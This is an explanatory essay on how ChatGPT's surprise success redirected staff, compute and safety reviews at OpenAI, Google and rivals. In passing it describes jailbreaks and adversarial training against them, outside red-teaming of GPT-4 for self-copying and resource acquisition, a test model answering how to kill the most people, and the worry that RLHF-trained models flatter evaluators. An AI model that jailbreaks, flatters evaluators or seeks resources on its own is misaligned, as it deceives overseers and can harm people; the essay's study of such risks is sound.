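# How surprise product successes changed safety and research priorities at AI labs

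## What AI labs and their safety teams worked on before ChatGPT

OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company, released the chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. It drew far more users than OpenAI had forecast. Later products also exceeded their makers' plans, including Claude Code, a programming tool from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

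A surprise success, a product whose adoption far exceeds its developer's forecast, brings in money and attention, but it also immediately needs engineers, computing power and managers' time. Critics, many of them former employees, say that products drew effort away from AI companies' safety work. The companies tend to answer that products gave their safety teams real problems to study and the means to study them. Judging between these accounts requires knowing what the labs were like in the autumn of 2022.

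### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in autumn 2022

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Training large models soon cost more than donors would cover, so OpenAI set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns, and in 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion. The nonprofit's board kept control. *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (Hilton, 2022), a post by an OpenAI researcher, quotes the paperwork that every investor signed. According to that paperwork, the partnership "may never make a profit", and its duty to the nonprofit's mission came before any duty to make one.

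OpenAI was small, with a staff of around 300, according to the *Fortune* article *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Its Research division trained the models, and a newer division called Applied turned them into products. Evan Morikawa, an engineering manager, told Orosz (2023) in *Inside OpenAI* that Applied began in the summer of 2020, when OpenAI wanted to sell developers access to its language model GPT-3. That October, Applied had only a handful of people, and nearly everyone else at OpenAI was a researcher. By the summer of 2022, Applied had about 30 engineers, who ran all its products from one codebase and one cluster of machines.

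Hilton also gave a rough count of the researchers, who made up about half the organisation in August 2022. About 100 worked on capabilities (making models able to do more), 30 on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend) and 15 on policy, so roughly one researcher in five worked on alignment. These counts are still the best starting point available, but they are one employee's estimate, from a post whose draft was reviewed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. In March 2026 Hilton added a note disowning many of the post's opinions and warning readers about misleading statements from OpenAI's leadership.

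Pressure to build products at OpenAI predated ChatGPT. Former employees told Kahn anonymously that the research agenda had narrowed to language after Altman became chief executive in 2019, and that the pressure grew after Microsoft invested because language models had immediate commercial uses. Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, defended the narrowing as a bet on the most promising path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Whatever the motive, ChatGPT's release in 2022 cannot fully explain a trend that former staff dated to 2019.

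Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Kahn counted about a dozen departures to the new company, many of them people who had worked on safety, and some former employees named OpenAI's change of strategy as one reason. But of the seven people on OpenAI's main alignment team at the time of the split, Hilton found four still at OpenAI in 2022 and none at Anthropic. OpenAI's work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, mostly stopped because Chris Olah, who led it, was among those who left. By the summer of 2022 Anthropic had roughly 50 people, Perrigo reported in *Inside Anthropic* for *TIME*.

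Google was much larger and had two separate AI research groups. Google Brain was an internal team, and DeepMind was a London lab that Google had bought, whose stated aim was to build AGI.

### Deployment safety and long-term safety research

Safety staff at these companies did two different jobs. Deployment safety deals with harms from products already in use, such as abuse or bad advice. Long-term safety research is the search for ways to keep future, more capable systems under control and acting as intended.

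OpenAI's policing of GPT-3 is a good example of deployment safety. The company had prepared for influence operations, in which a government or political group floods the internet with misleading text, and it capped the length of the model's outputs to make long propaganda articles harder to produce. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that staff caught and stopped hundreds of people misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A pilot study found that the length caps had little effect on violations. OpenAI rewrote its policies and built classifiers, programs that flag text containing hate speech, self-harm and similar content.

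Long-term research started from the worry that people might no longer be able to check an AI system's work once it was a huge codebase or a scientific paper that no reviewer could fully follow. OpenAI's alignment researchers therefore trained a model to write criticisms of its own summaries and gave those criticisms to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that the reviewers found 50% more flaws on average, and that the criticisms also helped when people had deliberately written plausible but wrong summaries. No customer had asked for this work, which was valuable for what it might teach researchers about supervising later systems. The same document, published three months before ChatGPT came out, lists interpretability and robustness as areas where OpenAI was underinvesting, so later gaps in either area may not be due to ChatGPT.

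### How human feedback made chatbots both safer and more pleasant

One technique sat across both jobs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. The procedure comes down to four steps:

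1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and engineers train the language model to imitate them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and the contractors rank them from best to worst.
3. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict the answer a person would prefer.
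4. The language model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Engineers can then collect new rankings on the improved model and go round again.

GPT-3's behavior without this training shows why alignment researchers cared about it. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced a list of further story prompts, while InstructGPT began the story. The list was a reasonable guess at how a page containing that request might continue, but it was useless to someone who wanted a story. Ouyang and colleagues called the original training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is a different goal from following the user's instructions helpfully and safely. They worked on OpenAI's Alignment team and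 saw RLHF as a building block for controlling much stronger systems. They also conceded that work on current models does not directly address the problems that would arise only with superhuman ones.

The same training made the model much nicer to use. The contractors preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size, and at equal size they preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should have come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). The final training of the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. OpenAI said that InstructGPT's original purpose was long-term alignment, not commerce, yet developers overwhelmingly preferred it. OpenAI (2022) said at ChatGPT's launch that the new model used the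 same method with slight changes, chiefly that trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant.

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether RLHF was safety research or product development. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says it "really" was safety research, because later safety methods depend on it and because useful alignment work gives developers a reason to invest in more. One objection is that making models sell better also speeds up the race to build stronger ones. I don't think the label can settle much. In practice, a researcher who spends a year improving a chatbot's answers with RLHF may be counted as safety staff in one tally and product staff in another.

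A model can also please people without serving their interests. Ouyang and colleagues noted that a business customer might want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want. OpenAI warned that models might learn to tell human evaluators what they want to hear.

### Why every team wants the same chips

Large models run on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A lab can use the same chip to run a small experiment, train a new model or answer customers' questions, because all three use the same kind of arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments and training, and serving compute is the computing power used to answer customers. A lab can't use the same chip time for both. The two uses aren't perfectly interchangeable, since a big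 training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them and a customer's question needs only a few, but they are similar enough that teams compete for chips.

Computing took up most of OpenAI's budget even before ChatGPT. Documents that Kahn saw projected $416 million in spending on computing and data in 2022, compared with $89 million for staff and less than $30 million in revenue. Long-term safety research also needed computing power. Anthropic argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Without enough chips, a safety team can't test its methods on such models.

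Unexpected demand increases competition for chips within a company, because the company has to divide up the chips it already has instead of arranging for more in advance. It may later use the revenue to buy more chips for everyone, including researchers, so a shortage in the first months is weak evidence of a lasting loss.

### Releasing gradually or holding back

OpenAI justified releasing products on safety grounds and called its approach iterative deployment. It argued that no lab can foresee every use and misuse of a general-purpose model, so a lab should release a model to a few users, watch what they do, fix what goes wrong, widen access, and apply the lessons to the next, stronger system. Its main evidence was its experience with GPT-3, which it had feared people would use for propaganda, when the misuse it found was spam. Murati told Kahn that nobody can build AGI "by just staying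 in the lab", and added that early exposure to weaker systems would make powerful ones less of a shock.

The argument for iterative deployment is serious, and the GPT-3 record supports it, but it depends on releasing systems "gradually". GPT-3 and InstructGPT both started as private trials, and OpenAI was still choosing customers from a waiting list for most of the InstructGPT project. ChatGPT was free and open to the public from the first day, yet OpenAI still described it as the latest step in iterative deployment. The method was supposed to keep mistakes small by limiting the size of each step, and a developer that badly misjudges demand has lost control of that size.

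Some former employees did not believe the argument. One told Kahn anonymously that talk of safety often seemed "a fig leaf for business concerns". Sutskever flatly denied that OpenAI had downplayed safety. He said that safety, once the job of a single team, was now every team's responsibility.

Google, by contrast, held back a chatbot it first called Meena and later LaMDA. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report on Fox Business, describes how two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed for years to release it publicly. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found a chatbot company. A Google spokesman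 replied that there is a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for daily use.

Safety was probably not Google's only reason for waiting. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that executives also feared for the company's reputation and for its search advertising, the source of most of its revenue. In December 2022 Gizmodo, citing CNBC, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had expressed a similar concern about reputation to staff. These concerns were also reasons to wait, so Google's restraint before ChatGPT can't show how much safety mattered on its own.

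Anthropic also held back a chatbot, and its decision is better documented. *Core views on AI safety*, from March 2023, states that the company trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research "rather than public deployments". In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The evidence for this motive is weaker because it comes from the head of a company that sells itself on caution. His account does fit the 2023 document, which says Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between it and other public systems had narrowed.

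### What would show that a product redirected a lab

Showing that a surprise success redirected a lab's safety work requires three things. First, people, chips, working time or the questions researchers study must have shifted. Second, the timing must fit, which rules out changes that were already under way. Third, there must be some record that the product caused the shift, since competition, boardroom conflict or the leaders' own beliefs could produce the same change in the same month. For the first condition, a safety team's share of the staff matters as well as its size, because the team can keep every member while the company triples in size.

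The evidence for these claims varies in strength. Documents from the time are the strongest, though a company's own documents are more reliable about what it did than about why. Testimony from named people is the next strongest. They may have a grievance or shares to protect, but they can be questioned about it. Anonymous reporting is weaker because outsiders can't assess a source they can't identify, but it is sometimes the only evidence available, since many of the people Kahn interviewed had signed nondisclosure agreements. Inference from timing alone is the weakest.

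A dispute from before ChatGPT shows how the test works. OpenAI at first limited access to its image generator, DALL·E 2, because it feared misuse. A former employee told Kahn anonymously that the company quickly dropped the limits once Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI said it widened access only after careful beta testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. Both sides agree that the policy changed, and the timing fits if the former employee's account is accurate. The evidence about the cause is one unnamed source's word against the company's. The former employee may well be right, but this evidence doesn't prove it, and the rival products were other companies' successes in any case.

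## The ChatGPT launch and the strain on OpenAI's staff, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI nearly dropped ChatGPT before releasing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that early testers didn't take to the chatbot because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, found it lacked the right data to train them, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort. Brockman said he had not known whether it would work.

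Others on the team remember the trial more favorably. According to an anniversary history by The Verge (2024), about one in ten testers used the chatbot every day, and two company founders used it for 12 to 16 hours a day. In mid-November, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made the final decision to launch, and the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to be ready by November 30.

The journalist Karen Hao writes in *Empire of AI* (2025) that OpenAI hurried because its executives had heard that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot, and they wanted to release theirs first. The rumour was wrong, as Anthropic was still holding Claude back. Kahn raised a more cynical possibility, that OpenAI launched when it did because it was raising a large sum from investors. OpenAI says the timing was a coincidence.

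Hao relies heavily on unnamed employees, so her account of the executives' motives is hard to check. If she is right, OpenAI was already setting its timetable out of fear of a competitor before it had a hit product, so ChatGPT's success can't fully explain its later haste.

### How far the forecasts missed

Some employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. Hao's book adds that OpenAI had set up server capacity for 100,000 users, the same number as the highest guess. Altman was off by about the same factor; he told an audience in January 2023 that he had expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

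The most quoted figure for ChatGPT's growth, 100 million users in two months, is an estimate that analysts at the bank UBS published in early 2023. It counts people who used ChatGPT at least once in January. Orosz records that Altman announced OpenAI's own figure on 6 November 2023, which was 100 million weekly users, a harder milestone to reach. The forecasts were far too low on either measure.

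Four of the people who built ChatGPT said much the same on the record in March 2023, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) for *MIT Technology Review*. "We've been surprised, and we've been trying to catch up," said Jan Leike, who led the alignment team. He added that he still did not understand what was driving the growth. The bets and the server capacity support their account, though a company might like to present a hit as a happy accident.

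OpenAI researchers who judged their work mainly by test scores had little reason to expect ChatGPT to reach 100 million users. Its underlying model, GPT-3.5, was not new, and Leike pointed out that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Schulman said ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests of ability. However, it was easier to use and better at guessing what people wanted.

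### What OpenAI checked, and whom it told

OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its safety checks. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team "didn't think of this model as a completely new risk", since GPT-3.5 was already in use. Staff and outside groups did some extra red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), and a group of trusted users sent feedback. The tests turned up unwanted answers, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave. The team worried most that the model made things up. Schulman said OpenAI went ahead once its "limited evaluations" suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than models already available.

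This test is a reasonable way to judge a model but a poor way to judge a launch, because the total harm from a chatbot also depends on how many answers it gives. Suppose ChatGPT gave bad answers half as often as the older model but was used a hundred times as much. It would pass OpenAI's test and still produce fifty times as many bad answers. With 100,000 users the difference might have been manageable, so the mistaken forecast was also a safety mistake, though nobody at OpenAI seems to have treated the forecast as a safety question beforehand.

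Many employees outside the project, including some in safety roles, did not realise that the launch had happened, according to Hao and Warzel. Leike, however, recalled that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Both accounts can be true if people tested a model without knowing when, or whether, it would go public. At least two safety staff, Leike and Agarwal, did work on ChatGPT.

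OpenAI's board is a clearer case. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, said publicly in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter (Fortune, 2024). She repeated this under oath in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about the lack of notice (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Musk's lawyers called Zilis as a witness and also represented her, so her evidence deserves some caution, but it matches what Toner had been saying since 2024. Both women must have meant the directors who did not work at OpenAI, since Altman and Brockman were also on the board and obviously knew about the launch.

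OpenAI has not really denied any of this. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after Toner left, replied that GPT-3.5 had been out for eight months when ChatGPT launched, that ChatGPT was a research project, and that nobody could have foreseen its success, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. This is a fair defence of judging ChatGPT to be a minor release, but a weaker one of not telling the board, whose job included checking such judgments. Toner told the court that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed. Her complaint was about oversight, so it would have been just as valid if ChatGPT had failed.

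### Hiring and computing power

In January 2023 OpenAI had around 300 staff, and its executives disagreed about how many to add. According to Hao's book, Altman wanted to hire only about 100 people, while other executives wanted about 500. They settled on 250 to 300, which meant roughly doubling the company. There was a case for hiring cautiously, since engineering manager Evan Morikawa told Orosz that "high talent density" was one reason OpenAI could release products so fast.

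The company soon exceeded the hiring compromise. Morikawa put the staff at roughly 700 by November 2023, about 400 more than in January. Hao reports that 30 to 50 people were joining each week, but that can only describe the busiest stretches, because net growth of 400 over about 42 weeks averages nine or ten people a week. By November, more than half of OpenAI's employees had arrived since January and had joined a company with a famous product, while most of their longer-serving colleagues had joined a research lab.

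Much of the growth was in Applied, the product division, which went from about 30 engineers in the summer of 2022, around a tenth of the company, to 130 in November 2023, almost a fifth. Morikawa gave no matching counts for alignment or for trust and safety, so his figures don't show which other groups' shares of the company shrank.

Some researchers also moved closer to the product. Applied's managers ran the ChatGPT team like a small startup, with its own code and cluster of machines, and seated researchers beside the engineers and designers. Most of these researchers came from the group that fine-tunes models after their main training. Morikawa said the aim was to avoid a split between researchers who only run experiments and product staff who only want to make money. He also said many feature requests were really research questions, such as how to make ChatGPT's answers more accurate.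 This work is hard to count as either a gain or a loss for safety, because a more accurate chatbot is both safer and more useful, but the work was on the current product rather than the future systems that most worried the alignment team.

Computing power was also short. Altman estimated the cost of each chat at "single-digit cents", and Kahn reckoned the total had probably come to many millions of dollars a month. Hao and Warzel reported that OpenAI took computing power away from research teams to keep up with ChatGPT's traffic, and that the servers still crashed repeatedly. Altman's testimony at the 2026 trial broadly supports this. He said that in 2023 "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using, according to Lopatto (2026). Hao and Warzel's report is good evidence of a shift in the first months, but they did not say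 how much of the lost computing power had belonged to safety researchers.

### A dozen people and 100 million users

Trust and safety staff write the rules for using a product, enforce them and detect abuse. Hao puts OpenAI's team at about a dozen when ChatGPT took off. At 100 million monthly users, a team of 12 would have about 8.3 million users per person, compared with about 8,300 if the highest bet had been right.

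The team was too small to police ChatGPT by hand, so almost everything depended on automatic tools. Even if each member had spent a full working month checking one user a minute, together they would have covered about 115,000 people, or roughly one user in 900.

But the ratio doesn't show how much abuse got through. Most users never try anything harmful, the model refused many requests, and good software can let a small team cover an enormous number of people. The two numbers also come from different dates, and the team may have grown by the time ChatGPT had 100 million users. The ratio also isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its safety staff, because demand reached a thousand times the most hopeful forecast and no company could have hired that fast.

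The quality of the tools is therefore more informative than the ratio, and Hao and Warzel's sources described it as poor. The traffic-monitoring system kept failing, and even when it worked, it gave staff only a limited view of what users were doing. Safety staff struggled to build a feature to automatically ban people who repeatedly abused ChatGPT. As OpenAI released more products in early 2023, it became harder to tell which product a given piece of traffic came from, and so harder to stop abuse.

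Some of the abuse was predictable. Heaven reported that users got ChatGPT to write songs about God's love for rapist priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Many used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. There was also fraud. OpenAI gave new accounts on its developer service a small credit, and people created accounts in bulk to collect it. According to Hao and Warzel, managers moved trust and safety staff off other kinds of abuse to deal with the fraud. The fraud cost OpenAI money, and it was also a safety problem because a ban can't keep out someone who can open endless accounts. Hao and Warzel also reported that some employees suffered mental health problems under the strain, and that people sometimes learned a colleague had been fired only when the colleague disappeared from the office chat system.

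This is some of the best evidence that a surprise success redirected safety staff. The change was specific, it came when demand surged, and the employees who described it blamed the surge. The main weakness is that they spoke anonymously. ChatGPT also may not have caused the fraud, which took place on the developer service, although its fame must have brought many people there.

OpenAI's staff said that during the same months they also collected the worst examples they could find, from viral posts and from users who wrote in privately, and discussed how to fix each one. They used adversarial training against jailbreaks. In this method, one chatbot writes prompts meant to make another break its rules, and the successful prompts go into ChatGPT's training data so that it learns to resist them. Agarwal told Heaven that going viral had made problems OpenAI already knew about "really bubble up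 and become critical".

Their account fits OpenAI's policy of learning by releasing, and there is no reason to doubt that the team learned a lot. But the problems Agarwal described were already known, and became urgent because of the number of users. She said the team had not "completely missed" the jailbreaks, and Leike also said that OpenAI had known about jailbreaking before the release. So the launch mainly forced the company to work on dangers it already knew about, in a hurry and with few people.

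### The argument over GPT-4

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Hao and Warzel reported that many members of the alignment team were uncomfortable with how quickly the company had launched GPT-4 and built it into other products, and thought they had not done enough safety work on it. A growing number of them also feared that more advanced AI could threaten human survival.

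Hao described the wider split in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*. She and Warzel had spoken to ten current and former employees. Staff who had joined to build products saw ChatGPT as proof of what the technology could earn and wanted to launch more, while those who feared AI saw 100 million people using it in unexpected and sometimes abusive ways and concluded that OpenAI should slow down. Hao added that the company had always had conflicts, and that ChatGPT raised the stakes.

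OpenAI's reply was that it had tested GPT-4 at length. At the launch it said that it had spent six months making the model safer and better aligned. OpenAI (2023), in a statement for that autumn's AI Safety Summit in Britain, described what outside experts had done before the release:

- Specialists in weapons of mass destruction compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon, but in some cases it shortened the research by several hours without making it less accurate.
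- Security experts found that the model could explain some software flaws but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It could draft realistic messages for tricking people if the user supplied background on the target.
- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Early versions failed.

These tests covered serious risks, and OpenAI used the results to train the model to refuse malicious hacking requests. Nathan Labenz, one of the outside testers, was still concerned. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that OpenAI gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse all unsafe requests, but it did not refuse when he asked how to kill the most people possible. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because he thought GPT-4 would do far more good than harm, but that the company was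 nowhere near having the model under control.

Labenz and the alignment team could both be right without OpenAI having misstated anything, because six months is a long time to test a product but may be too short to understand a new kind of system. The dates also give some reason to doubt that ChatGPT's success rushed GPT-4's release. ChatGPT did not yet exist as a product in September 2022, six months before that release, and Kahn reported in January 2023 that GPT-4 was already in testing and due that year. ChatGPT's success probably had more effect on how widely OpenAI distributed GPT-4 once it was ready. In the month of the release, OpenAI put GPT-4 into ChatGPT, which immediately gave it a huge audience, and began adding plugins, which connect the chatbot to other services. The last months of testing also coincided with the worst of the overload, although no one has shown that this made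 the tests worse.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint body for decisions of this kind, the Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company released it. The board had no say over whether to train such a model. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI said in its 2023 statement that it had "learned valuable lessons" from the review and would use them in designing its later rules on catastrophic risks.

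Two episodes suggest that the safety board's authority was shaky. In the first, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*. The safety board's records should settle how many it approved, but they are not public.

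In the other episode, Microsoft gave Bing users in India access to an early version of GPT-4 before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described this under oath at the 2026 trial, according to NeuronFeed. *The New Yorker* had reported that spring that Altman briefed OpenAI's directors for many hours without mentioning it, and that one of them, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the required review "was kind of completely ignored", as quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*.

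The India incident is strong evidence that a safety rule failed the first time it mattered, but much weaker evidence about ChatGPT, because Microsoft had its own reasons to try GPT-4 in Bing, which had about 3% of the search market against Google's 90%. The incident was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But Toner testified that the directors' main concern was Altman's leadership, not the safety of ChatGPT, as Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* recounts. She also said that there is no clear-cut way to test whether an AI model is safe, and that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

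## How Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic responded to ChatGPT, 2022 to 2025

ChatGPT also changed what OpenAI's competitors worked on. It could affect their safety work only through their managers' decisions, since it added no load to their servers and sent them no abusive users. The best evidence is therefore what those managers said and ordered at the time, and much of that leaked at Google.

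In the autumn of 2022, Google let the public use only a limited version of its chatbot, LaMDA. Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a research vice president, told the Associated Press that Google would not yet let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He said he didn't think it would be responsible for Google to drive that (Fortune, 2023).

### Google's code red

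Within about three weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management had declared a "code red", a company-wide order to put the threat from ChatGPT ahead of other work. Grant and Metz reported this in *The New York Times*, which had obtained a memo and an audio recording. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had "upended" the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build and release AI products until a conference in May. ChatGPT threatened Google's search advertising because people who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on ads.

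Moving trust and safety staff onto new products may have made those products safer, but it may also have left fewer people watching for abuse on older ones. Grant and Metz did not report how many people moved or what work the staff stopped doing.

Google's executives still discussed capping prototypes at 500,000 users and warning those users about false or offensive statements, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. The cap was half the number of people who tried ChatGPT in its first five days. But one executive pointed out that smaller organisations had "fewer concerns" about releasing such tools.

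Google has disputed how big the change was. Bloomberg's sources said that the code red required Google to add generative AI (software that produces text or images) within months to every product with more than a billion users. A Google spokesperson replied that the company had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally, and that most employees would not spend extra time on AI, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*. Pichai later denied declaring a code red, according to Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI*. Whether or not Google called it a code red, the memo and recording from the time tie the reassignments directly to ChatGPT.

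### Faster reviews and more risk

In January 2023 *The New York Times* described an internal Google presentation about releasing AI products sooner. It included a "Green Lane" that pushed the staff who check AI for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. Google also planned to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, and to "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Sam Altman, the chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, mocked the word in a tweet, saying it obviously meant "increase", which is probably right. He promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

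Google scored its products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public. At a meeting in December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, suggested to her staff that the company might have to compromise on some scores to release products faster. Child safety would still need 100%, but on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something". *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, reported her remarks and drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Outsiders can't say how much more bias an 80% product would show without knowing how Google calculated the scores, but this is unusually specific evidence of a company lowering a safety threshold to speed up releases.

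Google's safety and ethics staff told Bloomberg that they had orders not to obstruct generative AI tools or try to kill them. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in teams working on it. The responsible AI team had lost at least three members in January, including its head of governance and programs, as part of a round of about 12,000 layoffs. Given the scale of those layoffs, Google might well have cut the team even without ChatGPT.

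Two employees said that Google's ethics reviews of products and features had been almost entirely voluntary, except those for Google Cloud deals and sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children. Speeding up voluntary reviews removes less protection than speeding up compulsory ones, because teams could already skip them.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, lost their jobs in December 2020 and February 2021 after a conflict over the company's AI research. More than a dozen current and former employees called this a significant turning point and traced the decline of Google's ethics work to it. Gebru said people who warned of harm had never had much power. "If we were lucky, we'd get invited to a meeting," she told *The Washington Post*, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023).

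Gebru may well be right about the ethics team, but Google had kept its chatbot from general release for years, even if mostly out of fear for its reputation. ChatGPT weakened that restraint within weeks of its release.

Google also became more secretive. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to a *Washington Post* report in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Dean had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The *Post* attributed the new policy directly to ChatGPT.

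### Bard and the reviewers who objected

Google announced Bard, its chatbot answer to ChatGPT, in February 2023. A demonstration video contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply. At a staff meeting soon afterwards, an employee called the AI launch "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", according to Fortune (2023). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said he disagreed with the premise. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, said Google had hesitated because it "didn't think it was really ready for a product yet", as quoted in ITPro's *Google’s latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*.

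Many employees still thought Bard wasn't ready. In February one posted an internal message that began "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", and nearly 7,000 people viewed it. When Google asked staff to test the chatbot shortly before its release, one called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba diving answers would probably cause serious injury or death, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal.

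In March two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking the release. Two people told *The New York Times*, for an article excerpted in Communications Today, that Gennai then removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't hers alone, and that she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public that month.

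The original and edited documents are not public, so readers cannot compare them to check whether Gennai softened the warning. Even by her own account, the review was weak, because reviewers were not supposed to say whether an experiment should launch. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided to call new products "experiments" because the public might then forgive their faults. By Gennai's account, the label also kept reviewers out of the decision to launch Bard.

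There was also a reasonable case for the launch. *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes* (Prakash, 2023) reports that thousands of people had already tested Bard and that Pichai openly warned staff that "things will go wrong". Some employees thought that the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Others had complained for years that Google never released its best work for fear of bad publicity. A former employee said that before the code red, engineers could struggle even to get access to the company's most advanced models.

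### The merger of Brain and DeepMind

On 20 April 2023 Google combined its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into one lab called Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind, took charge. Jeff Dean became chief scientist, and one of his first projects was a series of large multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. Google later named its main family of models Gemini.

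Pichai and Hassabis emphasised speed in their official explanations of the merger. Pichai wrote in a staff note, which Google published, that a single team would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis told employees that building more capable AI safely required "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" (Google DeepMind, 2023). A few months earlier he had told *Time* that "we need to be careful" with very powerful technologies. He evidently thought that Google could be both fast and careful, but neither he nor Pichai explained in their notes how the merger would make AI safer. Pichai left Google Research, including its work on responsible AI, outside the new lab and under a different executive, James Manyika.

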